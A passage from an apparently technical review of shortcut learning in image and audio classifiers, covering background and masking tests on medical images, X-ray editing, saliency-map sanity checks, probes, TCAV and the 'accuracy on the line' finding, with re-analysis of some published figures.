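| Imagenette | 59% | 38% | 50% | 55% | 49.5% |
| Natural Images | 85% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Lung CT scans | 70% | 54% | 69% | 69% | 70.5% |
| COIL-20 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
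| Caltech 20 | 36.6% | 30% | 35% | 39% | 36% |

Imagenette and Natural Images contain photographs from many sources. The CT scans, COIL-20 and Yale Faces come from more controlled settings, and Caltech 20 is a mixture. The Fourier transform lowered accuracy on all six, so it can't be used to tell the two kinds of collection apart. The other transformations clearly lowered accuracy only on the photographs from many sources, as the researchers had expected.

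This pattern has another explanation. An object on a plain background may be just as easy to recognise after slight smoothing, so COIL-20 could stay at 100% even if the network used only the object. The rise for Yale Faces is more interesting, but that collection has only 165 original photographs. When the researchers also applied the wavelet transform to background squares, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.4% for COIL-20 and fell from about 17% to 13% for Imagenette. That fits their theory better, though the differences are small.

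Erukude and colleagues had already sorted the collections by how biased they expected them to be, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on a collection whose bias is unknown. They also warn that a collection can pass the test and still contain other shortcuts. Because the method trains new networks on the transformed images, it too can only show that a shortcut is available.

*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) describes a related test that cuts each image into tiles and shuffles them. This breaks up the objects, so a network that still classifies the images well must be using information within the tiles. That information could still come from the object, such as an elephant's skin.

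### Thirteen cancer datasets

The largest study from Shamir's group, *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer* (Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), applies the background test to 13 public cancer datasets of skin photographs, tissue slides, ultrasound images and CT scans. The researchers cut five squares of 20 by 20 pixels from each image, one from each corner and one from the centre. They then trained four common convolutional networks on the squares for five epochs. Accuracy was as high as 93%, and they concluded that results on these datasets might not reflect a real ability to recognise cancer.

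Okonoda and colleagues mostly compare these accuracies with 50%, which they call mere chance. But 50% is the right baseline only if half the test images show cancer. If 90% of them are harmless, a network that finds nothing in the squares can still be right 90% of the time by always answering "harmless".

The 93% figure looks like a case of this. All four networks scored 93.42% on squares from each of the four corners of the images in DermaMNIST, a dataset of 10,015 skin images. Networks that always gave the same answer would get identical scores, while networks that used something in the squares would almost certainly have made different mistakes in different corners. VGG16, one of the four, also scored the same on every type of square from two other skin datasets (80.21% for ISIC-2016 and about 80.5% for ISIC-2017), and on all four corners of the ultrasound images (73.08%).

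For some datasets, the study reports enough to check this. Recall is the share of real positives that a network catches, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

PathMNIST consists of small pictures of tissue from the bowel. For most of its squares, the network Inception V3 has an accuracy of 81.4%, and the other three figures in its row are 81.4%, 100% and 89.7%. The headings give these as recall, F1 and precision, but an F1 score of 100% is impossible when a fifth of the answers are wrong. They make sense as precision, recall and F1. If 81.4% of the test images are positive, a program that always gives the positive answer, presumably "cancer", has an accuracy and a precision of 81.4%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of

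2 × 0.814 × 1 / (0.814 + 1) = 0.897

These figures match the network's exactly. The other networks did slightly better than always giving the same answer. VGG16 scored 82.5% on the bottom left squares, which means it recognised about a fifth of the negative images. So the squares contain some information, but far less than an accuracy of 82% suggests.

Okonoda and colleagues say that the classes in this experiment were equal in size, which may be true of the training images but can't be true of the test images. The same problem affects ISIC-2018, another set of skin images. Accuracy on the squares is around 63%, and recall is below 10%. If the classes were equal, a network that detects 10% of cancers could classify at most 55% of images correctly, even with no false alarms.

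The share of cancers in the ISIC-2018 test can be worked out from the results for whole images. If *R* is recall and *P* is precision, then

share of cancers = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P)/P]

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong, and the denominator is the number of missed cancers and false alarms for each real cancer. On whole images, DenseNet-121 had an accuracy of 85.8%, a recall of 85.6% and a precision of 78.8%, which means that about 38% of the images show cancer. Always answering "no cancer" would therefore be right about 62% of the time. The other three networks give nearly the same result. The table uses the same calculation for ISIC-2019. For BreakHis, a collection of breast tissue slides, it uses the published image counts at 40 times magnification.

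| Dataset | Accuracy on squares | Majority-class rate |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, described as balanced | 81.4–82.9% | 81.4% |
| ISIC-2018, described as balanced | 61.2–63.7% | about 62% |
| ISIC-2019, described as balanced | 41–64% | about 65% |
| BreakHis at 40 times magnification | 54.7–72.7% | about 69% |

The balanced result for the ultrasound images is most likely missing. The table for that dataset contains the same 24 rows of numbers as the one for ISIC-2018, with some of the labels switched, and the numbers most likely belong to ISIC-2018. The ultrasound table lists DenseNet-121's accuracy as 85.8% on the bottom left squares and 61.2% on the whole images.

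Two results for skin and breast images are harder to dismiss. When Okonoda and colleagues used 458 images from each class of DermaMNIST, accuracy on the background squares was often above 90%. The images come from two clinics over more than 20 years, and some predate digital cameras, so they might well differ in ways that correlate with the diagnosis. The high accuracy would be strong evidence of a shortcut if the test images were also balanced. But other tests described as balanced in the study had classes of unequal sizes, so it isn't clear what baseline the 90% should be compared with.

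### Do the breast tissue squares count as background?

The other notable result is for BreakHis. With 405 images per class, most of the networks were 70–80% accurate on the squares and nearly 100% accurate on whole images. If the test set was the usual tenth of the images, it had about 81. A score of 75% on 81 balanced images is very unlikely to be luck. But if the test set had the same class proportions as the full dataset, 75% would be only slightly above the accuracy of always guessing the larger class.

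Even if the networks did find something in the squares, it may have been a sign of cancer. The corner of a skin photograph often shows only healthy skin, but these squares came from tissue slides, where even a corner can contain tissue. The stains colour cell nuclei purple and most other material pink. A tumour may pack more nuclei into the same area, so even the average colour of a tiny square could be medically relevant. Okonoda and colleagues say the squares are too small to show any meaningful tissue structure. A pathologist may not be able to make a diagnosis from squares that small, but they aren't necessarily background. A network scored at least 85% on squares from another set of breast slides, and Okonoda and colleagues describe those squares as containing plain tissue or small fractions of tissue.

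The networks might also have recognised patients. BreakHis has 7,909 images from only 82 patients, or about 96 images each. Okonoda and colleagues split each dataset into training, validation and test images, but don't mention keeping each patient's images in the same set, which Zech and colleagues did. In a random split, nearly every test image would come from a patient who also had images in the training set. A patient's images may share a shade of stain, so a network could use the shade to match a square to a patient and repeat that patient's diagnosis. This would work in the i.i.d. test but fail on new patients.

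Splitting the data by patient would test this explanation. Model and Shamir's control would also help. Here, that would mean training a network on squares from one breast dataset and testing it on squares from another. If the network still did well, the squares would probably contain real signs of cancer.

### Covering the lungs

*Mask of Truth* describes masking tests on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The researchers used lung outlines drawn by another program to make five versions of each X-ray: the whole image, the image with the lungs blacked out, the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the lungs alone, and the rectangle alone. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version to detect five conditions and tested every network on every version.

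Networks trained and tested on images without the rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five conditions, with the lowest score for pneumonia. To see whether a patient's details could explain this, the researchers trained a logistic regression on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It reached only 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks had probably found something else. Like a background-only test, this shows that the rest of the image contains useful information.

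Tests of the networks trained on whole images provide evidence about which parts of an image they use. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, their AUC was close to or below 0.5, the chance level, for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and partly collapsed lungs. When the researchers gradually enlarged the black area, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the black area covered the whole image.

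Some of the information outside the lungs is medically relevant. One of the five conditions is an enlarged heart, which stays visible when only the lungs are covered, and fluid collects around the lungs, near the edge of the mask. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to diagnose some of the masked images. The images with the lungs covered contained 35 cases of the conditions, and he found two, one of them an enlarged heart. This supports the view that the networks used something other than the usual signs of disease. But only one doctor was tested, the sample was small, and a network might detect real signs that he couldn't.

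The mask itself can reveal information. If researchers black out the lungs along their outline, the black area still shows the lungs' size and shape, which some diseases change. A rectangular mask hides the shape, but it also covers the heart and other structures between the lungs. The study therefore used both types of mask.

A mask also makes an image unlike anything the network saw in training. A network that fails when it sees only the lungs may be confused by the large black area, even if it normally uses the lungs. The researchers found that removing the lungs changed the networks' internal activations less than removing everything else did, so comparing performance on the two kinds of image may not be fair. Provided the mask's shape doesn't reveal the label, good performance without the lungs is stronger evidence than poor performance with only the lungs, because an unfamiliar black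 area should make the task harder.

### A shortcut inside the relevant region

The same researchers tested networks on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors look at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and compare its size with that of the cup, a hollow within it. These are the AUCs when training and test images had the same mask:

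| Visible part of the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks do best with the disc and little better than chance without it, which is roughly what one would expect if they use the intended feature.

The researchers then checked whether the networks were using the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma on its own. They changed the size of the mask in only one of the two classes. For the network trained only on discs, the smallest change was enough to raise the AUC from 0.78 to 1.0, which means it could separate the classes perfectly by a difference the researchers had introduced.

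This network was therefore very sensitive to the size of the visible area. In the original masked images, that size depends on the size of the disc, so some of the network's AUC of 0.78 may come from a shortcut inside the region it was supposed to use. Covering everything outside the disc can't reveal such a shortcut. More generally, a network can learn from the mask itself if the mask's size differs between healthy and sick patients.

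A good score without the disc also doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* cites an earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues in which networks still did well after the researchers removed the disc from the images. The networks may have found signs of glaucoma elsewhere in the eye.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

An editing test can leave most of the image intact. *RoentMod* describes a program that takes a real chest X-ray and a short text, such as the name of a disease, and produces a version of the X-ray that shows the disease. It adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise step by step, guided by the text. The program that removes the noise was trained on X-rays from a hospital in Boston.

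Before the researchers used the program to test networks, two radiologists looked at 800 of its edited images and found 93% of them realistic. Six conditions, including pneumonia, a lung mass and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), were each visible in 89% to 99% of the cases where they were requested. Emphysema and lung nodules were visible less often, so the researchers dropped them.

They then added one condition at a time to X-rays with no recorded disease and measured how four existing networks' scores for the other conditions changed. They expressed each change in percentiles, so an image that moves from the 30th percentile to the 60th used to score higher than 30% of images and now scores higher than 60%.

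All four networks raised their scores for conditions that nobody had asked the program to add. Ark+, a foundation model, was the least affected overall, but its scores for the tested conditions typically rose by 20 to 58 percentile points when the program added a lung mass. Scores from ElixrB, another foundation model, rose by 58 to 75 points for pneumonia and oedema. A smaller network trained only on the NIH X-rays showed less evidence of shortcuts than its counterpart trained on several collections, so more varied training data did not solve the problem here.

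Some of these rises were correct, because the program often added more than the researchers had asked for. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images where the program had added oedema, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each other condition. Heart problems often cause oedema, so the first figure makes medical sense, and a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct when the edited image shows one. A higher score for a hernia after the program adds oedema is harder to justify, since the radiologists found no medically unrelated conditions in most edited images.

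The program may also change images in ways that people can't see, and a network could respond to those changes instead of the disease. The researchers found changes in brightness only where each disease should appear, but they acknowledge that subtle changes could remain elsewhere. One could check by running the X-ray through the program without adding a disease and seeing whether the network's scores change. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar control when they swapped random patches as well as markers.

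The researchers also added edited images to a network's training data. This gives some reassurance that the edits contained real signs of disease, because the network improved on real X-rays too. These are its AUCs compared with those of a similar network trained only on real NIH images:

| Condition | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
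|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains were mostly smaller on the Spanish images, which neither network had trained on, and the score for a lung mass fell slightly. Removing shortcuts may not explain all of the improvement, because the editing program had learned what diseases look like from the Boston X-rays and could have passed on some of that information.

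When the researchers repeated the editing test, the new network relied much less on other diseases. But each edited training image contained only one added disease, and the network seems to have learned this pattern too. It tended to score a disease too low when another one was present.

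## Can one find the shortcut by looking inside the network?

In a masking or editing test, researchers first have to guess which part of the image to change. Looking inside the network might make that guess unnecessary. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that are supposed to have influenced the output, and DeGrave and colleagues used them to look for shortcuts in networks that detect COVID-19. Probes test what information the network's activations contain. Ideally, these methods would reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

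### How saliency maps work

A classifier calculates a score for each class before it turns the scores into probabilities. The simplest saliency map shows how sensitive one of these scores is to each pixel. If *S* is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the map's value at that pixel is the gradient

∂S/∂xᵢ

A value of 2 means making the pixel brighter by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation calculates the values for all pixels at once. For a model with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is just the two weights, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes.

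Gradient maps are often noisy. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Another method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients at a series of steps from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images.

Grad-CAM marks larger areas. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to a different pattern in the image. For each grid, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all the cells, which gives the grid a weight α. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

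map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where their values are 4 and 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a cell where their values are 0 and 3, the sum is negative (−0.6), so the map shows nothing there. The map keeps only the areas that raise the score, and the program enlarges it to fit the image.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

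A saliency map often outlines the object neatly, but this alone doesn't show that the network uses the object. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended at all on what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a useful map should change completely.

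Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, until training accuracy was above 95%. These networks had only memorised their images, but the Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit. Someone who saw only the map might have thought that the network had learned to recognise digits.

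Some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In an even area, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is uniform. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value also make a digit on a black background stand out whatever the network does, because the black pixels have a value of zero and are therefore blank in the map.

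*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the methods it tested responded to random weights if they left the gradients unmodified. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong region. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a newer kind of network and goes too far when it concludes from the large changes in the maps that the marked regions are "what the model sees".

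### The right region and the wrong property

Even an accurate map only shows where the network found its information. For example, a network might diagnose pneumonia whenever the lungs are bright on average, because the hospital with the most pneumonia has a machine that produces brighter images. If the score is the average brightness of *m* lung pixels, the gradient is 1/m at every lung pixel and zero everywhere else. A radiologist would probably be reassured to see the map mark exactly the lungs, even though the network has learned to recognise the machine.

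The same can happen with real shortcuts. An elephant's skin lies within its outline, so a network that uses texture may have much the same map as one that uses shape. Similarly, the glaucoma network could separate healthy from sick eyes by the size of the visible disc, and a map that marked the disc would look correct.

### Can people find a shortcut they don't suspect?

Published examples of maps that reveal shortcuts often involve a shortcut that the researchers already suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, where nobody suspects the shortcut. They planted shortcuts in photographs of dogs, knee X-rays, and hand X-rays that networks had to sort by the patient's stage of growth. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child in the stage before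 puberty. For other networks, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag, stripes or blur to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of its answers switched to the shortcut's class. In a normal network, fewer than 10% switched.

They then compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the shortcut, using a measure of visual similarity. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 high similarity. These are the results for images that contained the tag:

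| Map | Hand X-rays, network that used the tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network that used the tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but often also when the network didn't. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal one slightly more for the normal network than for the network with the shortcut. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for the networks with the shortcut, although it had failed the test with random weights. It may have marked the tag mainly because a tag has sharp edges, which would also explain its high scores for normal networks.

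None of the maps reliably revealed the background blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

If nobody suspects the tag, an engineer may only look at maps for images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps between normal networks and networks with the shortcut. On the hand X-rays, similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, so the maps from most methods differed. But a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, and an engineer usually has only one network, with no other to compare it with.

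The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the network with a shortcut, the median was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. Warning people about possible shortcuts changed neither median. SmoothGrad did make people somewhat more cautious, since those who hadn't been warned gave the normal network a 4, but 3 is still the midpoint of the scale. The median fell to 2 only when people were warned and also saw results from a method that tests for a named feature.

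*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective.

### Sorting thousands of maps

One odd map is easy to dismiss, and nobody can study thousands of them carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which looks for strategies that a classifier uses repeatedly:

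1. Calculate a saliency map for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score.
2. Group similar maps by spectral clustering. This method calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the similarities between the maps. A large gap in the series suggests how many separate groups there are.
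3. Look at each group and decide whether the strategy makes sense.

For the older classifier that relied on the copyright tag, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, and another used hurdles and other things that go with riding. The other two used the tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. This split suggests that the method groups maps partly by where the marked pixels are. It may therefore work less well when a shortcut moves around or spreads over the whole picture.

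SpRAy also revealed the neural network's reliance on the blue borders of aeroplane pictures, a shortcut nobody had suspected. Changing the borders confirmed the finding, so it doesn't depend on the maps alone.

That confirmation matters because LRP has weaknesses. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network's weights were randomized. A group of similar maps might therefore reflect similar pictures rather than a shared strategy.

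*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the maps as points on a plane, where a person can look for separate clusters. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images into groups for shortcut-correction methods, many of which need to know which images conflict. They found that it worked poorly when data were scarce and the shortcut was very strong. It also had trouble with complex features and with groups of very different sizes. This is a serious limitation for medical images, where there may be only a handful of conflict images.

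### Tracing an error back to the training images

When a network makes a mistake because its usual shortcut is missing, the cause lies in the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for it there. They take a test image and a training image, and calculate for each how its loss would change with every weight in the network. This gives two long lists of numbers, g_test and g_train, which they compare by the cosine of the angle between them:

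influence = cos(g_test, g_train)

If the influence is positive, a small training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image, whereas a negative influence means the step would increase that loss. Bacha and George then calculate the gradient of this influence with respect to each pixel of the training image, which gives a saliency map showing which part of the training image mattered for the test image.

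They tried this on a network that had to tell sheep from cows. In the training images, every sheep picture had a red square in the bottom right corner. The test images had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep, which didn't show what went wrong. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the new maps marked the square.

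This is a single example, but two further experiments support it. In one, the researchers trained the network for one more step on a training image, keeping only the 10% of pixels that their map ranked highest. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. In the other, they added a coloured square to some of the dog pictures in a training set, varying the share from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network increasingly mistook ships with the square for dogs, and more of the pixels that the maps ranked highest fell inside the square.

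The method doesn't require anyone to suspect the square. But the sheep errors appeared only because the test images lacked it. In an i.i.d. test, every sheep would have had a square, so there would have been no such errors to investigate. Someone could trace correct answers instead, but they would have less reason to. The planted squares were compact and brightly coloured, so the experiments don't show whether the method would expose a shortcut such as blur.

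### Turning explanations into words

A person still has to interpret the maps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, handed part of this job to language models. Their classifiers had to recognise sounds such as applause. The method works as follows:

1. Divide each recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of pieces, and estimate which ones matter most to the classifier's output.
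2. Keep roughly the most important 10% and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have another language model pick out up to five concepts that recur in the descriptions of 30 recordings. Keep a concept only if at least three of the six models produced it.

The researchers planted five possible shortcuts by choosing training clips where the target sound occurred with a second sound. For each target, they trained one classifier on these clips and another on clips without the second sound. The scores below are for the classifiers trained with the second sound. Each score averages the share of target clips the classifier recognised and the share of other clips it correctly rejected.

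| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

Four of the classifiers did significantly worse without the second sound, which the researchers took as evidence that these classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. For the bird classifier it found only a "continuous sound", although someone who listened to the clips could have recognised the wind. It reported no planted shortcut for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned one, or for the five classifiers trained without the second sounds.

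The bird result is also the least certain case of shortcut learning. The bird clips with and without wind were different recordings, and the ones without wind may have been harder to classify. Even the classifier trained without wind scored lower on the clips without wind (0.762) than on those with it (0.845). For cars and liquids, the equivalent scores were nearly the same.

"No false alarms" here means no false reports of the planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the concepts included "beep" and "explosion". The researchers suspect that the beeps were fragments of music and that the language models mistook dense clapping for an explosion. An engineer who didn't know which shortcuts to expect might have spent time investigating both.

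Still, this is a fairly realistic test of finding an unsuspected shortcut, because nobody has to name the sound in advance. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it doesn't strictly look inside the network. It has the same blind spot as a saliency map. If a classifier recognises applause by the hum of a particular microphone, the important pieces may still contain applause, and the descriptions would probably mention only the applause.

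### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some feature, such as the patient's sex, from the activations in one layer. If the probe succeeds on new images, the network represents that feature.

This matters in medicine because X-rays contain information about patients that doctors cannot see. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's race from X-rays. A network trained to detect disease might therefore also encode race and use it as a shortcut. But Glocker and colleagues have stressed that a network can encode such an attribute without using it for the diagnosis. Likewise, the Waterbirds networks represented the birds well but often relied on the background to classify them.

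A probe can't show whether a network uses a feature, because it can also detect information that has no effect on the output. Suppose a network's last activations are two numbers, *a* for signs of disease and *b* for the patient's age, and its score for the disease is 2a + 0b. A probe can read the age perfectly from *b*, but changing *b* doesn't change the score, so the network doesn't use it.

A probe for age can succeed even when the network has no separate record of age. Suppose half the patients are older, and 80% of the older patients have the disease but only 20% of the younger ones do. If the activations encode only a perfect diagnosis, a probe that labels every sick patient "older" and every healthy one "younger" is right 80% of the time. Researchers should therefore test the probe among patients with the same diagnosis.

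### From encoding to use

One way to test for use is to combine a probe with a gradient. The method that helped warned participants reject the dog classifier does this. It is called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Adebayo and colleagues collected 325 images for each concept, such as the hospital tag or the wrist, and trained a linear probe to separate them from other images. The probe's weights give a direction in the space of activations. TCAV then calculates how fast the class score changes in that direction:

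sensitivity = (gradient of the score with respect to the activations) · (direction of the concept)

In the example with two activations, the gradient is (2, 0) and the direction for age is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a sensitivity of 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the score doesn't respond to age. If the score were 2a + b, the gradient would be (2, 1) and the sensitivity would be 1.

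In the experiments with planted shortcuts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for networks with and without the shortcut were too similar to raise suspicion.

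Brown and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network uses an attribute such as age by varying how strongly the network encoded it and observing whether the network's errors changed. The network is probably using age if the gap in error rates between older and younger patients widens as the encoding gets stronger, and probably not using it if the gap stays the same. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it links the attribute to the network's mistakes. The gap could still change for another reason, since some signs of disease also vary with age, and the network's encoding of them may become stronger or weaker along with its encoding of age.

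An encoding can also be hard to weaken. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups of people remained easy to separate in a model's representations after researchers had removed the apparent bias.

Their own toolkit, ShortKit-ML, combines probes with other tests of a network's representations. It checks whether the representations still contain information about an attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. To see how far agreement between methods can be trusted, they made artificial activations for two groups and shifted some of the values in one group relative to the other. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, 5 of 12 methods detected a difference, and with 0.8 or more, 8 did. But the 12 include the three methods that always give false alarms, so probably only two of the five detections at the smallest shift reflected a real difference. Requiring seven methods to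 agree removed the false alarms but also meant that the smallest shift went undetected.

The results for real X-rays also suggest that counting how many methods report an attribute is a crude measure. Within each network, exactly the same methods reported both age and race, although these attributes divide the patients very differently. Cajas and colleagues think their yes-or-no thresholds hide real differences in signal strength. As with any probe, someone also has to name the attribute and have it on record for every patient.

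### Confirming a suspicion or finding a surprise

Probes, TCAV and the test by Brown and colleagues therefore help only with a shortcut that somebody already suspects. A probe can confirm that information about the shortcut is available, and the other two give evidence that the network uses it. A saliency map can support a suspicion if the shortcut is visible and confined to one place. Adebayo and colleagues advise making the map from an image that contains the suspected cue, for the class associated with that cue. Because maps also mark tags that a network ignores, it is safer to remove the cue afterwards and see whether the network's answer changes.

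SpRAy, training feature attribution and the audio method can find a shortcut that nobody suspected, because a program picks out the pattern and a person only has to recognise that it is odd. So far, they have mostly found shortcuts that are easy to point to, such as a tag, a border, a coloured square or a burst of laughter.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an audio classifier uses a shortcut, and the audio method clearly identifies three out of four learned shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a shortcut falls to 20%. But the three-in-four detection rate comes from only four learned shortcuts, all of them sounds that a person could hear and name. The method might miss faint traces of a scanner or a microphone far more often, and finding nothing would then hardly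 change the engineer's estimate.

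## Does good performance on new data settle the matter?

Testing a network on data from another source can also expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. The test adds less when ordinary held-out accuracy already predicts performance on such data, as it does very well for many kinds of images.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the main evidence in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and older methods such as nearest neighbours. For each pair of data sources, they trained many models on the first source and tested them on held-out images from both. They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on the first source (i.i.d.) on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the second (o.o.d.) on the vertical axis.

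Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so good models would bunch together at the top of an ordinary plot. To spread them out, the researchers stretched both axes with the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. They then fitted a straight line to the points. R² measures how well the line fits, and equals 1 when every point lies on it.

| Training images | New images | R² | Models |
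|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection built in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection built in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | Camera traps at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
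| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | Camera traps at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Models usually did worse on the new images, but their accuracy on the original images predicted by how much. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the models fell close to a line. Changing a model's size, settings or amount of training data generally moved it along that line rather than off it. On CIFAR-10.2, networks also stayed on the line when the researchers tested them after every epoch (R² = 0.99). An engineer who saw validation accuracy rise could therefore have predicted that accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 was rising too.

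This is a good reason to take validation curves seriously. If the better networks had gained their accuracy mainly from shortcuts that failed on the new images, they should have fallen below the line.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. Two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. On the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their width changes by a factor γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the result is approximately

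probit(o.o.d. accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(i.i.d. accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, i.i.d. accuracies of 84%, 95% and 99% fall to about 76%, 88% and 95%. The random movement barely affects accuracy, because in so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses.

A shortcut breaks this assumption. If backgrounds predicted the label in training, the classifier probably gives them some weight, so changing the backgrounds moves the images in a direction the classifier uses. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the line can disappear if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models.

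### When better scores go with worse ones

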